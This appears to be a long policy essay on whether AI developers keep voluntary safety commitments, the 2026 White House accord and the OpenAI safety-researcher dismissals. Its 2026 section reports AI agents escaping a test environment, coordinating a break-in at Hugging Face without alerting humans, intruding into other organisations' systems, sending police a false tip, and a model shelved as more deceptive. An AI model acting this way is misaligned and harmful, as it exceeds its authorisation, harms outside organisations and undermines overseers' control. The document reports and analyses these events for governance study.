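The differences between groups of companies are more informative than the average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that four leading developers founded in July 2023, took the top six places, with a mean of 74 percent against 41 percent for the other companies. This may be a small success for industry self-regulation, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. Or the companies that joined may have already been doing the work and had more staff to write it up. The scores come from a single date, so they cannot show whether any company changed its behaviour because of its commitments.

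### A promise with a deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that were easier to check. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

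The French summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. This is a strict standard, because a company that published a detailed framework but left out one element would still fail.

A simpler check is whether a company published a framework at all. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to do so.

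These two cases are the clearest broken promises the checks found, because the deadline passed more than a year earlier and anyone can look for the document. Neither company appears to have had a public fight over its leadership.

xAI met the February deadline only with a draft, which covered future models. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that date in May, and published a full framework in August 2025. Several of xAI's co-founders have left over the years, but Musk's control of the company was not in dispute when it missed its own deadline.

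Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later, and that report was short. Google described the first release as experimental. It had promised the White House that it would report on significant new models, but the promise set no deadline, so Google can say it kept it. Still, the report was late, because a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and they had been using this one for weeks. A conflict over Google's leadership does not explain the delay.

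### Grades for nine companies

The AI Safety Index covers much more than whether companies keep their promises. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing policies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the governance and accountability category, OpenAI's C was slightly better than Google DeepMind's C-, even though, of the two, only OpenAI had been through a boardroom collapse.

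These grades involve more judgement than Wang and colleagues' points, and they partly reward companies for agreeing with the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy organisation that runs the index. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could lose marks on both without having broken any promise.

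The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, a finding that doesn't depend on the index's grades. Some of the companies cited what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these retreats as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The four retreats are better evidence about the industry than anything that happened in OpenAI's boardroom, although they are not fully independent, since these companies watch one another closely.

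### How Anthropic's pause commitment disappeared

Anthropic's retreat is the easiest to follow because the company logs every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments, which Toner later suggested to the Senate as a starting point. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not have the required safeguards ready before a model crossed a capability threshold.

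The early changes were small. In October 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

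The large change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a confident claim that they were safe, but a longer laboratory trial had not shown that they were dangerous either.
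- The political climate had turned against regulation, so other companies were unlikely to face similar requirements.
- One company might find it impossible to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Firstpost reported that the company was more direct in a statement to Business Insider, which blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

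Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on a footnote in its old policy, an escape clause that made the commitment formally conditional. Williams and Freund describe the clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version onward, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections.

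But many people had understood it as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

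"Withdrew" fits the record better than "broke", because Anthropic had not concluded that a pause was due and it kept its existing safeguards. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. The rewrite removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. A promise gives outsiders little protection when the company can revise it just before it becomes difficult to keep, even if every revision is honest and public.

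The board remained in control throughout. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's self-governance procedures did not prevent the change, and there is no sign that anyone needed to bypass them.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the addition of regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, and a public list of safety goals. Their main reservation about both was that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work.

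One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic appears to have kept this promise, but it chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

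Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains narrower commitments to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic will hold such a model back if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risks are contained. It will also do so if every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. The policy leaves the decision to Anthropic in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation that worried critics most.

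In a filing on 10 November 2026, before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for such models "based on what we expect from future models", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold is met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or will, largely because AI is doing the research. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind this judgement because Anthropic has not published all of them. METR had reviewed the unredacted text of the relevant section of an earlier Risk Report, and thought the public version understated how much progress had already sped up. The review was a useful outside check, but it took place under rules that Anthropic wrote.

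On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. The delay came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which suggests that the commitment was a poor guide to the company's conduct both before and after it was withdrawn.

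### Do crises predict broken promises?

The table below uses Wang and colleagues' scores as a rough test, counting a company as having "largely kept" its promises if it earned at least 20 of the 30 points. Three of the 16 companies, OpenAI, Stability AI and Inflection, had something like a leadership crisis between making the commitments and the end of 2024. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generator company Stability AI, resigned as chief executive in March 2024 after pressure from investors. Inflection lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft the same month. The table also includes three companies that did not sign the White House commitments, classified by their record on the Seoul deadline.

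| | Largely kept | Largely not kept, or not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Leadership crisis** | OpenAI (83%) | Inflection (37%), Stability AI (37%) |
| **No leadership crisis** | Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon (67%), Meta (67%) | Eight companies, from IBM (53%) to Apple (13%); on the Seoul deadline, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai |

Among the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, one of the three with a crisis largely kept its promises, compared with five of the 13 without one. There is no real difference between those rates, 33 and 38 percent. The comparison also depends on counting Inflection as a company with a crisis, which is doubtful because nobody fought openly over who should run it. If Inflection is counted in the other group, the companies with a crisis do better, at one in two against five in 14.

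The comparison also depends on the two-thirds cutoff, which Amazon and Meta only just reach, and on the use of scores from 2024, before Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. The large developers also have more people to write public reports than Stability AI or Inflection did, so resources could explain the scores better than leadership does.

Comparing the same company before and after a crisis would be more informative, but nobody seems to have done this for OpenAI in 2023. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, and the first AI Safety Index came out more than a year after Altman's dismissal. The existing evidence rules out the strongest claims, since OpenAI has a good published record even though its board collapsed, and Mistral missed a clear deadline without any boardroom crisis. It cannot show whether a crisis makes broken promises somewhat more likely.

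### Commercial pressure as a common cause

People who see the two failures as connected can reasonably reply that commercial pressure causes both. Directors who resist it may end up in a public fight and lose, as Lostri and colleagues thought had happened at OpenAI. When directors do not resist, the company's promises weaken quietly, without a crisis. If so, we should not expect crises and broken promises to occur at the same companies, and the table is not evidence against a connection.

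That also makes the theory hard to test, because it can accommodate almost any arrangement of the table. Its supporters need evidence of a different kind, and several findings would help them:

- **Timing.** Companies would weaken their promises more often just after a rival's release, or just before raising money, than at other times.
- **Cost.** The same company would keep its cheap promises and neglect the expensive ones.
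- **Exposure.** Companies in the closest competition would have worse records than companies under less pressure.
- **Records.** Internal documents would show managers setting a safeguard aside to protect a launch date or a sale.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit the prediction about cost. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, while only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the White House list. But none of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though that should not have been expensive. The results fit the prediction about exposure poorly. The companies racing to build the most capable models had the best scores, and Apple, which was barely competing with them, had the worst.

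The best evidence for the theory is Anthropic's own admission that competition made it drop a safety commitment. The admission is credible because a company has little to gain from making it. Amodei has not disowned it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also argued that a responsible company can lead its rivals to improve by attracting staff and customers who care about safety. He said that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies became more interested in that practice.

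The November delay, however, is evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. OpenAI had also shelved a model that autumn after disappointing safety tests. But one morning's rise may have had other causes, and a six-week delay probably does a leading developer little harm. A year's delay, while a rival took its customers, would be a much better test of both the company and its shareholders.

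## 2026: agent breaches, dismissed researchers and a voluntary White House accord

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 followed a summer in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computer systems. Critics of self-governance had no comparable evidence in November 2023. The breaches affected outsiders, involved several companies, and could be understood without guessing at a director's motives.

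### From one breach to more than 100 warnings

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information that would help them complete a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter of 10 August, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, noted that OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in until several days after it happened.

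OpenAI published its own account and gave two outside groups, METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research, six days of supervised access. Casar drew on their findings in his follow-up letter of 2 September. Roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another, about 700 had joined the attack, and none had alerted a human. Agents had first accessed the internet without permission on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued both times.

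The two ignored flags are stronger evidence about self-governance than the size of the attack is. A model's behavior might surprise any developer, but OpenAI's internal warning system worked twice before the company discovered the breach.

The outside investigators could examine only 26 June to 13 July, not what agents had been doing in May, and they did not see all of the models' output. METR left open whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. Casar also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework and whether the required safeguards were in place before testing began. OpenAI's August reply did not include the answers, which would help show whether the company broke a written promise or kept one that was too weak.

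Other incidents soon came out. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unauthorised actions during its tests. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki. The company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months before independent researchers revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). By the start of October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to what it called "misaligned agent activity", and its agents had targeted the Australian government twice.

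Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

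Regulated industries have accidents too, so accidents at four developers are not enough to show that the AI industry can't govern itself. The reported warnings from inside OpenAI are more relevant. On 29 September The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed safety concerns months before the models began hacking outside systems. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman in which House Democrats later summarised the report. Two employees had said that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

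If that is accurate, it is some of the best evidence yet for the incentive argument. The case resembles the rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024, except that this time a serious incident followed. It would still be hard to prove that better monitoring would have stopped the agents.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), reported that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. Coxon then repeated his warning in testimony. A video headline on the CBS News site described an Anthropic whistleblower as doubling down. CBS News also published *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

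Most of the earlier insiders had come from OpenAI, so a resignation from its supposedly more careful rival helped critics argue that the problem was not just Altman. But Coxon's main charge was a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which is harder for outsiders to check than an allegation that Anthropic broke a particular rule.

His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. The two men may have disagreed less about the danger than about whether a responsible person should keep working at the company.

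### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text takes up one page, and the signatures are on a second.

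Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team tests whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
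3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no new legal duty, though it leaves room for laws or regulations later. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that the accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution and described it as "a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026).

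Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection made the White House commitments of July 2023 but did not sign the accord. The accord also covers how a company supervises itself more than those commitments did, setting up a chain of people who check one another's work.

That chain ends with the board. A committee that hears from outside auditors would be better informed than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. But it must also be able to make an unwilling chief executive fix the problems it hears about, and the accord does not address the threats that defeated the old board. OpenAI already had a safety and security committee that could halt a release, so this part of the accord may have changed little there.

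### Two accounts of three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". It had accused them of sharing information with an outside safety organisation, which it did not name.

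The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs", and that they feared OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

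Their individual stories differ a good deal:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning understandable to the people monitoring them. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
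- Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could see only because of a mistake by OpenAI's IT staff, and that she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a significant breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what each researcher had done.

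According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

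Both accounts are plausible, and both could be partly true. A company that has just had a security disaster has good reason to protect details of its infrastructure, because they could help an attacker. But someone investigating how agents escaped from that infrastructure might need some of those details. Disappearing messages would have made it harder for OpenAI to find out what the researchers had shared. But many people use them for privacy, and using them doesn't show that anyone leaked anything.

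The researchers may also have had little legal protection. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said California law generally protects employees who report to the government or within their own company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared.

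OpenAI's vagueness is a problem even if the company was right. Employees who know only that three people lost the company's trust have a reason to stop talking to outsiders at all. If they knew exactly which rule their colleagues broke, they could avoid breaking it and still talk to evaluators.

### What critics concluded

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) connected the dismissals to the accord. Their experience includes working inside a frontier developer and helping AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. They noted that Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on 12 September, and that Brockman had signed a promise to work with an outside auditor on 29 September. Within days, OpenAI reportedly fired people for sharing information with evaluators.

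A company can sincerely offer an auditor access to agreed material while forbidding staff to share anything else, as most audited companies do, so the two policies are not necessarily contradictory. The difficulty is that OpenAI alone decides which disclosures are allowed, and can change its mind after an employee has made one.

OpenAI's record on disclosure gives Turner, Scorah and Koch a better argument. The company acknowledged its role in the July breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and it kept at least one other incident quiet until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had not been "as fast as we would have liked". If a company reports mainly what others are about to discover, outsiders can't take much reassurance from its not reporting other problems.

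They also accused OpenAI of failing to act on its own warnings about monitoring. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he wanted to avoid a race toward AI systems that people cannot monitor. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described in its technical document as harder to monitor. Pachocki may have been sincere but unable to commit his company to going first, the problem that Lostri and colleagues described in 2023.

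Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, based its case against self-regulation on the Hugging Face breach alone. Dozens of technology companies had responded to the breach by forming a voluntary safety alliance. In the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, J.B. Branch said the breach should end the "illusion" that such initiatives could replace government oversight. He wanted Congress to require safety tests, independent audits and incident reports, and to let regulators remove dangerous systems.

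The breach supports some of these demands better than others. Mandatory reporting would address OpenAI's slow disclosures. An auditor with access to the logs might have noticed that tests continued after the security alerts. The power to withdraw a product would have helped less, because the agents escaped during testing, and at least one of the models was not yet on sale.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets AI companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a company could satisfy the wording of the third commitment by hiring an evaluator for six days and showing it only part of the record. Wheeler had put the accountability argument more bluntly in *The empty national AI policy framework*, which discussed Trump's earlier national framework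 for AI: "Power does not regulate itself."

Others wanted to build on the voluntary system. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had recommended that governments accept the companies' offer to help set common standards, provided government and civil society took part and someone could enforce the standards. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argued that the accord needed binding enforcement or federal oversight. Supervised industry bodies elsewhere offer some experience of how that works.

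### What House Democrats asked OpenAI

Both Republicans and Democrats were concerned about the breaches. Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July, according to House Homeland Security Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident*. Greg Casar and other House Democrats wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Casar found both companies' answers inadequate, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

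Casar called the October dismissals "outrageous" and said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

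The House members also wanted OpenAI to promise that it would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information and that it would keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The first promise is broader than the law Bullock described and would be difficult to keep as worded. Safety information can include details that would help someone attack the company, so OpenAI would need to specify which outsiders could receive which information.

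The House members also noted that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had left out the two employees' early warnings. The omission shows how little a voluntary answer can reveal. Casar's staff learned of the warnings from a newspaper and could not have asked about them before then.

Casar and his colleagues gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply. The company does not appear to have published an answer by early December. Like the senators who wrote to Altman in 2024, they could not force it to respond.

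### The case for self-policing

The Trump administration presented the accord as proof that competing companies could agree on safety without new rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility. Trump also promised not to stifle a technology he expected to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

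A voluntary agreement has some advantages. Six competitors signed a common list of controls within weeks of the worst disclosures, while bills before Congress would take much longer to have any effect. Companies can also revise a one-page agreement quickly if they find that it includes the wrong tests. The administration had not left everything to the companies, either. In June Trump had signed an order to give the government a look at powerful models before release, though the final version cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

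OpenAI could point to two decisions that went against its immediate commercial interests. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

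According to Constantin's account of the House members' letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, which also counts in the company's favour. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, its new monitoring system flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

The shelved model is the best of these examples. OpenAI withheld a finished product from sale after an internal test found a problem, and nobody outside the company seems to have had the power to order this. It shows that internal safety tests can override a release date, which critics in 2023 and 2024 doubted.

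It is harder to know how much the decision hurt OpenAI. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a little longer for a new flagship model. The pause on the most capable models evidently did not stop OpenAI from launching new products. While Altman was putting off the stock market listing, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Delaying the listing spared OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but it still faced pressure from private investors.

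The replay is weaker evidence, because OpenAI knew what the monitors were supposed to find. The next incident may look quite different.

The company's restraint also came after the July breach, while journalists, members of Congress and regulators were watching. It may have become more careful because it learned from its mistakes, or because it feared what officials would do if it made another. Supporters of self-governance would emphasise the first explanation. If the second is right, the company shelved the model partly because of outside pressure.

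### When reporting became "not optional"

Some of that pressure came from officials who, unlike Casar, could compel answers. In the week of the accord, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Nolan reported. These inquiries fit the definition of external oversight much better than the accord does.

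The White House soon moved away from a purely voluntary position. Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the White House responded by declaring that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. Its Super Intelligence Force warned that this process "is not optional".

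Three weeks earlier Trump had said the companies should police themselves. The change concerned disclosure, the part of the voluntary system that had performed worst over the summer, but it left much unsettled. A duty to report needs a definition of an incident, a deadline, a recipient and a penalty for not reporting, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. The EU's AI Act already has a reporting duty backed by fines.

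### How 2026 differs from November 2023

The November 2023 crisis was about who ran OpenAI. In 2026 nobody seriously challenged Altman's position, and the dispute was over who could tell outsiders what the company knew. Members of Congress and outside investigators made much the same complaint about the whole company that the old board had made about Altman.

OpenAI explained the researchers' dismissals almost as vaguely as its board had explained Altman's. In both cases, people who could not see the evidence came up with their own theories, and the most popular was that the dispute was really about safety. WilmerHale's review later cast doubt on that theory in Altman's case, which is a good reason to be cautious about it in the researchers' case too.

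No staff revolt on the scale of 2023 appears to have followed the dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The theory of superstakeholders would predict this, because employees with shares had much more to lose from Altman's departure than from that of three safety researchers. But Altman was also far better known inside the company, and many employees may have believed OpenAI's account of what the three had done.

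The evidence about the industry is better than it was in 2023, when it came from one company's boardroom. Agents or models from at least four developers entered systems they should have stayed out of, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave Congress answers that Casar considered incomplete. However, Anthropic reported its own models' break-ins and published a critical assessment of them, while outsiders were the first to expose some of OpenAI's incidents. The evidence that executives put a launch schedule ahead of warnings still comes only from OpenAI, as do the dismissals that followed.

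## From Enron to Sarbanes–Oxley: when a corporate scandal becomes law

More than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. It moved much faster in 2002. The telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed an enormous accounting fraud on 25 June, and 35 days later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which changed how public companies in the United States report their finances. But WorldCom was the second big scandal in seven months, and Congress had very nearly failed to pass a law after the first, at Enron.

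### Two scandals and a stalled bill

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, hid debts and losses in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. Its shares fell from about $90 in August 2000 to less than $1 by 2 December 2001, when it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron.

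*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) reconstructs how the law passed. Congress held more than forty hearings on Enron. The House approved a fairly mild bill on 24 April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. In the Senate, the Democrats wanted stricter rules but had a majority of only one. Republicans on the Banking Committee proposed more than 100 amendments, most of them from Phil Gramm of Texas. The chairman, Paul Sarbanes, finally won over Michael Enzi, the only certified public accountant in the Senate, partly by allowing up to two accountants to sit on a new board that would oversee auditors.

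The committee approved the bill in June by 17 votes to 4, but the bill then stalled again. The Senate majority leader could hope, at best, for a vote sometime after the August recess. Opponents were telling reporters that the pressure for reform after Enron had faded.

WorldCom then disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which made its profits look much larger. Its bankruptcy on 21 July was bigger than Enron's. The Senate majority leader moved the vote up to July, and the Senate passed the bill 97 to 0. On 25 July the House approved the final text 423 to 3 and the Senate approved it 99 to 0. Bush signed it on 30 July.

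WorldCom was one of several pressures on Congress. Scandals had also broken at Adelphia, Global Crossing and Tyco, midterm elections were due in November, and the S&P 500 had lost more than a third of its value in a year. Romano cites a count of 471 stories about corporate scandals on the main evening news programmes between January and July 2002, up from 52 in the same months of 2001. One trade paper wrote that the accounting industry's lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". Senator Jon Corzine, who sat on the Banking Committee, thought the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other later scandals. He was probably right, but so much happened at once that we cannot tell how much WorldCom alone contributed.

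### What the Act required

Five parts of the Act resemble things that people have since proposed for AI companies:

- **Independent audit committees.** Every listed company must have a board committee, made up entirely of independent directors, that oversees its auditor. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about the accounts.
- **Certification.** The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's financial reports. Wilfully certifying a false one can mean up to 20 years in prison.
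- **Internal-control reports.** Managers must assess each year whether the company's procedures would catch errors and fraud. At larger companies, the outside auditor must check this assessment.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Public companies may not punish employees who report suspected fraud to the government or to a supervisor.
- **A public audit board.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members. Until then the profession had largely supervised itself.

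The first three of these are rules about how a company governs itself, while the last ended a system of industry self-regulation. Congress left company decisions to directors and managers, but it made them answer for specific statements and gave outsiders the power to check those statements. A chief executive who misleads investors about a public company's finances risks prison. OpenAI's old board, by contrast, had to rely on Altman's account of the company's safety processes.

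Few of these ideas were new. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, had tried in 2000 to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. The accounting profession had support from both parties in Congress, so he had to settle for a partial ban. Two years later Levitt and his former chief accountant were advising the Democrats who wrote the Sarbanes bill, and the Act prohibited most of those services.

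### The dispute over crisis laws

Romano, a law professor at Yale, calls several of the Act's rules "quack corporate governance" because Congress prescribed them without evidence that they worked. She reviewed 16 studies of fully independent audit committees. Ten found no sign that complete independence improved a company's performance or made its accounts more reliable, and one gave inconsistent results. She thought three of the other five had serious flaws. A few studies suggested that a director with financial expertise helped more than complete independence did, but the Act only requires companies to disclose whether they have such an expert.

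Romano blames this mismatch on the crisis. Legislators felt they had to pass something, the groups most likely to object had lost credibility, and advocates had proposals ready. A few days after Bush urged boards to stop making company loans to executives, the Senate added a ban on them without debate. Romano would turn the four rules she criticises into options that companies could decline, and she would require Congress to periodically review any law it passes in an emergency.

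Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, similarly argued in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2009) that regulation often comes from the public's need for action in a crisis rather than from sound principles. He argued that this had happened in 2002.

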